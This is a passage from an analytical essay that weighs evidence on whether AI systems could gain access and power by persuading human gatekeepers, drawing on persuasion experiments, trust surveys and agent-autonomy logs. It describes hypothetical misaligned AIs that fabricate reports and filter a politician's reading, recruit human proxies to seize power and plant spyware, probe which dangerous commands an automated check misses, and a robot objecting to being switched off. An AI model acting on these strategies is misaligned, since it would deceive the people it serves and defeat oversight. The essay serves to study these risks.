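Premise 3 requires reliance to follow trust, and Jones and colleagues measured both. In their first experiment, which gave participants feedback, they rated how likely they would be to follow each model's advice in real life. The always-wrong model averaged 2.5 out of 7 and the always-right model 4.1. Participants recognised that the always-wrong model had made many errors, yet it had just persuaded 61% of them to accept its answer to the final question, about which they had been unsure. In the second experiment, people without feedback rated the always-wrong model as incorrect somewhat more often than the always-right one, but followed both equally.

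In the first experiment, people rated one model lower and also followed it less, so stated trust had some connection to behavior. But most people took the model's advice despite their low opinion of it. One explanation is that people gave these ratings after the last conversation and had found that particular argument convincing despite their general doubts. Another is that they had no better information to rely on.

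Participants were also poor at working out why a model had misled them. After four or five wrong answers with feedback, they thought the true explanation, that someone had told the model to argue for wrong answers, was about as likely (5.9 out of 7) as the model making mistakes (5.7). Similarly, if the finance chief's agent misdirected a payment, she could see that something had gone wrong but not tell whether the agent was incompetent or misaligned. She might then correct the error and keep the agent.

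### Approving what an agent proposes

Many firms plan to have an agent propose actions and a person approve them. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without adequate checking, can undermine this arrangement. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, where someone follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Both can happen at the approval step. A finance chief might approve a payment that doesn't match the invoice, or fail to look for a missing entry because the agent has marked the month as closed.

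People check more carefully when someone will hold them to account. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which accountability for accuracy reduced errors of commission. A finance chief who is accountable for the accounts she signs would probably check more carefully than a volunteer answering film questions.

Effort may not be enough if the reviewer can't tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which the AI's advice was correct 75% of the time. Depending on the interface, participants rejected 35% to 44% of its wrong advice and 23% to 32% of its correct advice. Richer interfaces made people accept more of both, and the experimenters detected no improvement in people's ability to tell correct advice from wrong.

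A reviewer at a firm couldn't reject a quarter of all valid payments, because the suppliers would complain. Suppose she could reject no more than 1% of them, and was no better than these participants at telling good proposals from bad. Signal detection theory, the standard statistical model of such tasks, treats her suspicion of each proposal as a score. The scores for good and bad proposals follow bell curves of the same width, but the average is slightly higher for bad ones. When fitted to the experiment's figures, the model implies that she would catch only 2% to 3% of the bad payments. A real reviewer who has the purchase orders should do much better. The value of her approval therefore comes from the independent information she has and uses, and a careful reader without it would add very little protection.

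An approval step may also make people more willing to adopt an agent. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. If approving payments gives a finance chief a similar feeling of control, she may accept an agent that she would have refused to let act alone. The agent would not have to persuade her, and how much safety the approval step added would depend on how many bad payments she stopped.

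### From quiz answers to company accounts

None of these experiments gave a machine control over anything valuable. The conversations in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and most of the participants were psychology students. When a wrong answer cost participants money, they lost only a small sum, such as a dollar of bonus in the admissions study or 10 cents in the film experiments. People may well be more careful with a company's money, and the film experiments give some reason to expect this. The results bear more directly on the public version of the claim than on what a regulator or a board would do.

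Taking advice also differs from delegating power. Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer can ignore the next one, but a single decision to let an agent pay suppliers covers thousands of later decisions. This could make people more cautious at the start and less attentive afterwards. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from over 119,000 people and examined acceptance from two perspectives, AI as a tool and AI as an agent. They found that the system's capability and role both influence acceptance.

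In the advice experiments, too, participants were given the system at the start. The results can show that people tend to use a machine they have available and often follow it when it is wrong, but not whether a firm would buy the agent, how long its managers would keep checking its work, or whether they would withdraw its permissions after a serious error.

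## Experiments on how persuasive AI systems are

Even if premise 4 is right and a system would need to do a lot of persuading, that is reassuring only as long as AI systems are bad at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 meta-analysis in which AI was no more persuasive than human communicators on average, but in the paper's own trials AI was more persuasive than expert humans.

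### Champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model, and the experimenters didn't say which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

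The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, and the most persuasive of them won £1,000. The table gives each group's average effect on opinion compared with the control group.

| Persuader | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) |
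|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Best tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with the AI as a sparring partner | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to argue with facts and evidence | About 13 |

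The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

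The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

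Whether it matters that persuasion fades depends on how quickly people make the decision. If a board discusses an AI's permissions at several meetings over half a year, its members have time to return to their earlier views. But if a finance chief widens an agent's permissions on the day of the conversation, they stay in place until somebody reviews them.

### Many claims, true or false

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the experimenters made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37.

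In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, changing opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average. After one month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

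Later training affected persuasiveness more than size did. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also had a small open model draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with that of a much larger commercial model. A developer could therefore make a model more persuasive, deliberately or by accident, without making it generally more capable.

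Automated fact-checking, validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims in the 2025 trials as accurate. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims look more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of the persuasion, since telling a model to fabricate information didn't make it detectably more persuasive.

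False claims did the AI little harm either. In the 2026 trials, people were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (r = 0.05). A finance chief is better protected than someone in a 14-minute chat, because she can take a week to decide and ask an auditor. If the same mechanism operates in firms, she could remove much of an AI agent's advantage by limiting its requests to 50 words and taking her time over them.

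### From opinions to actions

A gatekeeper has to act on a proposal, which takes more than agreeing with it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions by entering their name and email address on a website. In two experiments with 14,779 people, conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

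The versions of the AI that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the two effects were unrelated (r = 0.05). In the second, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. A later, exploratory analysis suggests this is because the AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but got signatures mainly from people who did.

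If that pattern holds in firms, an AI would have most success persuading a finance chief who already wanted to hand over supplier payments but hadn't yet done so. Her decision would be weak evidence for premise 4, because the AI wouldn't have had to overcome a refusal.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, included a task closer to a finance chief's work. Participants in this task believed they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one of the funds, while a control group read cards slanted toward the same fund. Those who talked to the model changed their allocation more often and were more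 willing to stake the bonus than the control group.

In a similar task about food supplements, the model had no detectable effect on what people did. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. In the policy task, explicitly telling the model to manipulate people raised the share of its replies containing tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt from 9% to 30%, but didn't make it detectably more effective. Because results vary so much between settings, a model's success in persuading online volunteers is weak evidence that it could persuade a company's board.

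Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested something like this on a small scale in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for winning them over. On about half the questions, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose that answer 46% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% with a human persuader. People who worked alone got 70% of the questions right, compared with 55% for people Claude was trying to mislead.

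AI has been better than trained people at changing opinions, and better than motivated but untrained people at persuading others in ways that cost them money. Together these results suggest the prediction is optimistic, though neither quite contradicts it.

### What a gatekeeper would have to grant

Nobody in these trials gave the AI any access or authority. There seems to be no published trial in which an AI tries to persuade a responsible person to grant either, although a few studies come closer.

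In one experiment, described by MIT Sloan, researchers tracked 72 Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. *Validating LLM Output?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that when the consultants tried to check the model's advice, it responded with appeals to logic, trust and emotion, and sometimes overwhelmed them with data and analysis they hadn't asked for. A gatekeeper who questions an AI agent may therefore face more persuasion the harder she checks. But the consultants were judging advice about clothing brands, and their decisions didn't affect what the AI could do.

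*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 85 people talked to a robot and then had the chance to switch it off. They were more likely to leave it on if it objected. But leaving a robot on in a laboratory is harmless, so they had little reason to override its objection.

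The most direct attempts used a person in place of the AI. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, played an AI confined to a computer. Volunteers who were sure they would never let the AI out played its gatekeeper, and he reported that some of them let it out. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody can tell what worked or whether it would work on someone with real responsibilities.

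*Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 study, used interviews and a survey to find out how software practitioners decide whether to give agents permissions. Their decisions depended on the scope of the permission, the risk, the task and the environment, and they also cared about whether they could undo an action. How closely they watched an agent varied with trust, time and fatigue. An agent seeking more access might do better by describing a request as small and reversible than by arguing that it deserved to be trusted.

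Persuasive skill matters more when several people must consent. In the debater trials, 48% of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. Suppose, as an illustration, that three sceptical officials each changed their minds independently at these rates. The AI would win over all three 11% of the time, and a human persuader 1% to 4% of the time. If one official's consent were enough, the AI would succeed 86% of the time and a human 56% to 71% of the time. Real officials would be harder to persuade, and they consult each other. Still, the AI's advantage is proportionally much larger in the gatekeeper version of the claim, where every official must agree, than in the willing-actor version, where one is enough.

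### How much persuasive skill would be enough

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* describes a hypothetical AI that tries to make a busy politician distrust a longtime adviser, with little need for eloquence. She once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and her state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells her that the adviser is undermining her. An AI-fabricated think-tank report criticizes his record, and emails from constituents, some also fake, demand action on an issue he told her to ignore. When she asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives her the weakest arguments. She believes the AI because it has usually been right and because it controls much of what she reads.

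A critic doubted that AI would influence decision-makers more than human advisers do. Technical advisers often exaggerate the dangers in their own field or have political biases, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived. The critic expected AI advice to cause similar problems, which democracies would also survive, unless decision-makers stopped understanding the issues and had to defer to AI on nearly everything.

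The author replied that human advisers have reached few decision-makers, who still did most of the important thinking themselves. An AI could be an assistant and trusted adviser to many officials at once, and could summarise the documents and conversations they relied on. The critic said they had been picturing somewhat weaker systems, and agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to ones this capable. But the critic thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for deferring to a competent adviser.

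That objection is correct under the definitions used here, and it weakens premise 4. A record of good advice shows that an AI is useful, which doesn't count as persuasion. Selective summaries do count as persuasion, and often as deception, but an AI can filter a politician's reading only after she has made it her assistant. Control of information could help a system move from a minor role to a powerful one, but it doesn't explain how the system got the minor role.

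*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that even where persuasion is necessary, an AI would need to be only slightly more persuasive than people. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained control of countries, so an AI could try the same through human proxies. It could support many at once, drop those who made no progress, and wait years for a crisis. An easier target would be the head of an AI company, who probably expects AI to turn out well and is fond of what the company has built. Through that company's models, the AI could reach huge numbers of users and slip spyware into software all over the world.

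The essay replies to a friend who thought that society notices attempts to seize power and pushes back. It argues that failures don't matter much to someone who can keep trying. This argument seems hasty, because each failed proxy might expose the plan and make people wary. The argument about company heads is stronger, since it requires only one success and the target already wants to believe.

Some readers of the essay doubted AI's skill at persuasion. One suggested that evolution has made humans unusually good at persuasion, so AI might surpass them in mathematics long before it does in persuasion. The debater trials are evidence against this for text conversations between strangers. The same reader pointed out that persuasion often depends on who is speaking and on social pressure, as well as on words. The trials don't rule this out, because nobody met face to face and none of the persuaders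 already knew the people they were persuading.

### Avoiding a known persuader

If an AI is known to be very persuasive, people could refuse to listen to it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were answering people in the industry who had suggested that a highly persuasive AI could talk the world's politicians into banning dangerous AI. If one leader met such an AI and came out with completely different views, they ask, "Who would raise their hand to be next in line?" They add that they wouldn't talk to it themselves.

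This partly supports the doubter, because if an AI had to be extraordinarily persuasive to gain power, people might become suspicious and stop listening to it. Yudkowsky and Soares are not reassured. They argue that a system able to succeed despite such suspicion would need to model people in great detail, and that the same abilities would help it escape its operators' control.

The argument is much weaker when the skill is modest. A finance chief whose support for wider permissions rose from 40 to 53 on a 100-point scale would probably feel that she had thought it over. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also report that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. The debater trials used the kind of general-purpose chatbot that hundreds of millions of people talk to every week.

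People become warier of an AI when they catch it misleading them. Liu and colleagues looked at quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. These quiz takers later followed Claude's suggestions 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The analysis was exploratory, and people who see through one bad argument may be more resistant to persuasion in general. But quiz takers who saw through a human persuader showed no such drop, which makes that explanation less likely.

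Even after the drop, people followed Claude about as often as they followed human persuaders. They also needed to know the right answer to catch it. A finance chief often can't know whether an agent's case for removing an approval step is sound until long after she has removed the step. If the agent made the same case to twenty finance chiefs, each would see one reasonable-looking decision, and they would have to compare their decisions to notice a pattern.

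## Surveys of trust and records of use

In the experiments on advice and persuasion, researchers presented an AI to volunteers who had little at stake. Surveys and usage records cover people who chose whether to use AI and how much to let it do. If premise 3 is right and people withhold access until something convinces them, those who distrust a system should mostly avoid it, or at least not use it for important work.

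### Users who say they distrust AI

One of the largest surveys on the subject is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Only 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems (Jersey Finance, *Global Study*), yet 58% of employees intentionally used AI at work (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). Among employees, 66% relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said AI errors had affected their work (KPMG, in ITWeb's *Building trust in AI*).

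Separate totals for AI use and trust give only a minimum for the share of people who use AI without trusting it. That share is at least the percentage who use AI plus the percentage who don't trust it, minus 100%. HRD's *Australia lags in trust despite AI growing use* reports that 50% of Australians used AI regularly and 36% were willing to trust it. Even if everyone willing to trust AI also used it regularly, 14% of Australians used it regularly without being willing to trust it, which is more than a quarter of regular users.

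Two surveys of software developers allow the same calculation. *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), from the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, asked roughly 33,000 people how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output in their work. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers, and the Japanese news site @IT reported the results in *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026).

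| Survey | Relied on AI | Lacked trust | Both, at minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne and KPMG, Australia only | 50% used it regularly | 64% weren't willing to trust it | 14% |
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | 78% used it for development | 46% distrusted its accuracy | 24% |
| Sonar, 2026 | 52% didn't always check its code before committing it | 96% didn't fully trust its code to work | 48% |

The Stack Overflow figure contradicts premise 3 only if using a tool counts as giving it access. A developer who distrusts AI and reads every line it writes has given it very little access. Sonar's figure is a bigger problem for the premise because it concerns people who sometimes add AI-written code to a project without checking it. But someone who trusts AI code 95% of the time doesn't "fully" trust it, and Sonar profits if developers worry about unchecked code. Sonar also surveyed only developers who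 had used AI at work in the past year, so it left out anyone who avoided AI out of distrust.

Distrust does seem to reduce use a little. In the 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 21% of developers with more than ten years' experience highly distrusted AI's accuracy, compared with 17.5% of those with one to five years'. The more experienced group was the most distrustful, but 47% of them still used AI every day, compared with 55% of the less experienced group.

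### Whether trust has grown with use

Stack Overflow has asked about AI in its developer survey every year since 2023. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Over the same period, the share who viewed the tools favourably fell from over 70% to 60%.

The 2026 result is harder to interpret because the survey question changed. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents now have some trust in AI's output, compared with 31% the year before. In 2025, people chose a point on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". In 2026, 14,304 people chose among these statements.

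| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone who chose an answer beginning "I trust it". The first of these answers, trusting output only when one can easily verify it, hardly describes trust, and a developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could easily choose it in 2026 without having changed their mind. Only the two groups who trust AI for "many tasks", 23% in total, come close to trusting it unchecked. In 2025, 33% said they trusted AI's accuracy, so trust could have risen or fallen, depending on which 2026 answers count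 as trust.

The share with a favourable view is easier to compare and barely moved, from 60% to 62%. Use probably rose slightly. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% of respondents in 2026 used no AI tools, which implies about 83% used some. But Our World in Data notes that the usage question also changed, from AI tools in the "development process" to AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work.

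Stack Overflow recruited its volunteers through its own site, blog and mailing list between June and August, according to Libnanews' *Developers*, so these figures can't be assumed to represent all programmers. Such a sample might overstate enthusiasm for new tools, but it could also understate it, because the developers who depend most on AI may be the least likely to see the survey. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they visited the site less for simple questions now that AI could answer them.

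Frequent users also tend to think better of AI. In the 2026 survey, 71% of daily users viewed it positively, compared with 62% of all respondents. In a smaller survey that Stack Overflow (2026) published in March, 38% of daily users said that lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 47% of weekly users. One explanation, in line with premise 3, is that people who trust a tool use it more. But people may also come to trust a tool because they use it, or stop using it after a bad experience and so no longer count as daily users. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

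General trust in technology companies is another poor guide to how much people use AI. The public relations firm Edelman found that this trust fell by three percentage points worldwide going into 2026, as Semafor's Rachyl Jones reported in *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (2026). Edelman's researchers say that distrust is a barrier to adoption. If so, it didn't stop ChatGPT from growing from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI.

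Even these totals can exaggerate how much people depend on AI. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it infrequently, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They point out that personal computers took three years to reach 20% of adults, but that buying a computer was a much larger commitment than opening a free website.

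Programmers are now far beyond those levels. Anthropic says that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for its 2026 report. *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese technology site's article on the report, says that more than half of the employed developers who used coding agents had done over 60% of their development tasks with them in the previous month. Both figures describe people who had already chosen the tools, and both come from companies that sell them. Still, the objection that people only dabble with AI no longer applies to this group.

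### Letting an agent act without approval

An AI system's influence depends more on what people let it do without asking than on how many people use it. In late April 2026, Stack Overflow surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals about AI agents (*Agents on a leash*, 2026). It found that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier, and that daily use had risen from 14% to 37%. But 63% rarely or never let an agent run entirely on its own, and 60% blocked agents from making changes to a system without approval.

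People adopted agents quickly but kept control of what the agents did, and they worried mainly about accuracy and security. This looks like good evidence for premise 3, but the worries shrank as use grew. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern fell from 57% to 47%, and the share for security fell from 56% to 44%. The worries also didn't prevent heavy use. About 80% of the software architects surveyed were concerned about accuracy, yet 52% of architects used agents every day, a higher share than among developers.

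By default, Claude Code used to ask its user for permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command, but users could switch on "auto-approve" to let it work without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports from usage logs that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

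Anthropic suggests that this gradual rise reflects steadily growing trust. That would fit premise 3 but not premise 4, since people would be responding to the agent's useful work rather than to its arguments. But some people who found the agent unreliable presumably gave up long before their 750th session, so the rise could come partly from cautious users leaving. People with little experience of the agent also already let it work without approval in one session out of five.

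Most people in the Stack Overflow survey rarely let agents run alone, but Claude Code users do so often. One reason both results can be true is that the survey counted people and Anthropic counted sessions. As an invented example, suppose that 80 occasional users have five sessions a month each and approve everything automatically in 10% of them, while 20 heavy users have 100 sessions each and do so in 40%. Four fifths of the users rarely let the agent work alone, yet it works alone in 840 of 2,400 sessions, or 35%. How much unsupervised work an agent does depends mainly on its heaviest users, who are also the most inclined to trust it.

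Experienced users still pay attention. They interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between messages from the user), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That interpretation is plausible, and watching in this way can be a sensible way to supervise someone competent. But the reasons people gave for interrupting were mostly about performance. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much, at 17%. An agent that did its task well while also pursuing some other aim would give its user little reason to interrupt.

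Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one, so oversight can decrease as tasks become more complex, without anyone deciding that the agent deserves more trust. Claude classified these actions, and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the results afterwards, so the true level of oversight may be higher or lower.

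### What approval was worth

In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code users for permission at each step. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check would instead review each action and block those that looked destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The company argued that approving permission prompts had become a habit. Users approved 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions already began with permission checks switched off.

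Nearly all the commands may have been safe, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness. To test this, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, who worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% among those who had seen few prompts and about 5% among those who had seen 50 or more. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

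Suppose a misaligned agent tries three dangerous commands and needs only one to succeed. If the attempts are independent, at least one gets past a human reviewer 99.7% of the time and past the automated check 30% of the time. The agent would have a better chance against the check if it could work out which commands the check tends to miss. The testers weren't protecting their own projects, though, and people with something to lose may read more carefully. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests they think harder about a plan than about a single command.

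Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells a product that is more useful when people leave it running. It says that business users who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more finished changes to their code, although people who chose the mode may have been more productive anyway. It also reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled study because users chose their own mode and only some accounts were included.

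Anthropic acted as a gatekeeper and looked for evidence before it widened the agent's permissions, roughly as premise 3 predicts, but it didn't need to convince its customers. Someone who had never touched the setting began letting Claude Code act without approval because the default had changed. Anthropic planned to make the same change in most of its other apps from late October. Large companies had more say, since the mode stayed optional on their plans while their administrators reviewed it. At Garner Health, one company-wide setting made it the default for all employees.

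Some people go further and remove themselves from the process. The forum post *AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations* describes the "Ralph Wiggum loop", a short program that gives a coding agent the same instruction repeatedly until the task is done, with nobody watching. According to the post, people routinely run such loops overnight, and the usual advice is to begin without guardrails and add them when something goes wrong, rather than to extend trust in stages.

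The post calls these loops the most popular way to work with coding agents, but it gives no figures, so this is only an impression. Anthropic's logs don't settle how common the loops are. In early January, 99.9% of turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 minutes, but that analysis covered interactive sessions and may have missed programs that restart an agent all night. At least some unattended work is confirmed. Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles, has agents that try to improve its research results overnight and leave finished code for people to review in the morning. According to the post, the practice is more relevant to accidents than to misalignment. Still, anyone who runs such a loop has given a system hours of unsupervised access without waiting for evidence that it is safe.

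### Hospitals, banks and government

Programming is unusual because a bad edit is often easy to find and undo. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that adoption is far slower where mistakes have serious consequences. They wrote that "extremely strong safety-related speed limits" already applied to highly consequential tasks, often because of regulation such as the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices. They predicted that adoption would generally remain slow for these tasks.

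Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic examined were in software engineering, and no other field, including finance, accounted for more than a few percent. Most of the actions carried little risk, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Even programmers mostly keep AI away from systems that customers are using. In 2025, 76% of those who answered Stack Overflow's question about future uses didn't plan to use AI to deploy and monitor software. In 2026, only 20% of those developing with AI used it to deploy, run or repair live systems, while 67% used it to write code in areas they already knew.

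Some gatekeepers have also refused to allow AI agents. In the 2025 survey, 28% of respondents agreed that their company's security team had strict rules against using them. Such rules are only partly effective, since KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that nearly half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, such as by uploading sensitive information to public chatbots. Those uploads give an AI system data that the employer meant to withhold, but employees can't give it control of the company's payments this way.

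Other figures suggest faster adoption. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 36% of respondents in healthcare, 35% in government and 31% in banking used agents every day. But Stack Overflow mostly reaches programmers, so a typical respondent from healthcare is more likely to maintain a hospital's booking system than to treat patients. The groups were also small. If the 1,100 respondents were spread evenly over the 13 industries listed, each group would have about 85 people and a margin of error of around ten percentage points.

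Energy companies had the lowest daily use, at 17%. Banks were at 31% and financial technology firms at 55%, a difference that is probably too large to be due to chance. Both handle other people's money, but established banks have stricter regulators and more layers of approval, so we would expect them to use AI less if the gatekeeper version of the claim were true. Banks also have older computer systems, which could slow them down even if they trusted AI completely.

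Consumers have also begun to delegate some decisions to AI. EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets and found that 84% had used AI in the previous six months and 16% had used AI that acts without human intervention. About 11% let AI refill shopping carts automatically or manage banking tasks. EY combined the two, so most of that group could have used it only for shopping. The survey also found that 66% considered human oversight essential, and EY concluded that adoption was outpacing confidence. That may be true, but these figures don't establish that anyone who had used autonomous AI also considered oversight essential. Because 16% and 66% add up to less than 100%, all of those users could be among the 34% who didn't call oversight essential.

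Company reports are no easier to interpret. KPMG found that 88% of organisations were embedding AI agents in their workflows, products or other operations, but only 24% of technology executives reported a return on investment from several uses of AI, according to ITWeb. An organisation with one small trial can count as "embedding" agents. Uber says it assigned more than 70% of its requests for code changes to agents, according to Libnanews, but a request may change anything from a single word to a whole program, and engineers still review some of the work. Armed forces publish even less, and neither a survey of programmers nor a commercial developer's logs would show what a classified system is allowed to decide.

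Percentages can also hide the uses that matter most. In a sample of nearly a million actions, the 0.8% that appeared irreversible amount to about 8,000. A coding agent might take 200 actions to fix one program, while an agent that approves a loan might need only one, so counting actions makes coding look more dominant than it is. Anthropic identified groups of actions that included retrieving patients' medical records, which Claude rated as fairly risky but not very autonomous, and trading cryptocurrency for profit, which it rated as highly autonomous. The company couldn't tell which of these actions were real and which were simulated.

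On balance, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up for decisions about patients, loans and public services, as far as public figures show. This supports the doubter, because institutions that could use agents widely have so far given them little authority. But the surveys suggest that these institutions hold back because of errors, security and rules. Stack Overflow, for example, asked about accuracy and data privacy, but not about whether an agent might have aims of its own. That reluctance may not last once agents make fewer mistakes.

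AI also enters the same institutions less visibly, through software. A finance chief who refuses to let an AI agent pay suppliers may still make the payments with software that another agent helped to write. In Sonar's survey, 58% of developers said they used AI in work on mission-critical services, meaning software whose failure would seriously damage an organisation, and only 48% of all respondents said they always checked AI-written code before committing it.

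## Two products people wanted despite warnings

Surveys can show that many people use AI they don't trust, but they can't show how a product spreads while experts are warning against it. Detailed public records of this exist for two recent products, OpenClaw and GPT-4o. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people install on their own computers and give access to their files, email and messages. GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT for 15 months. Both are well known because people wanted them despite the warnings, so they are evidence that this happens, but not of how often.

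### An agent with the run of the computer

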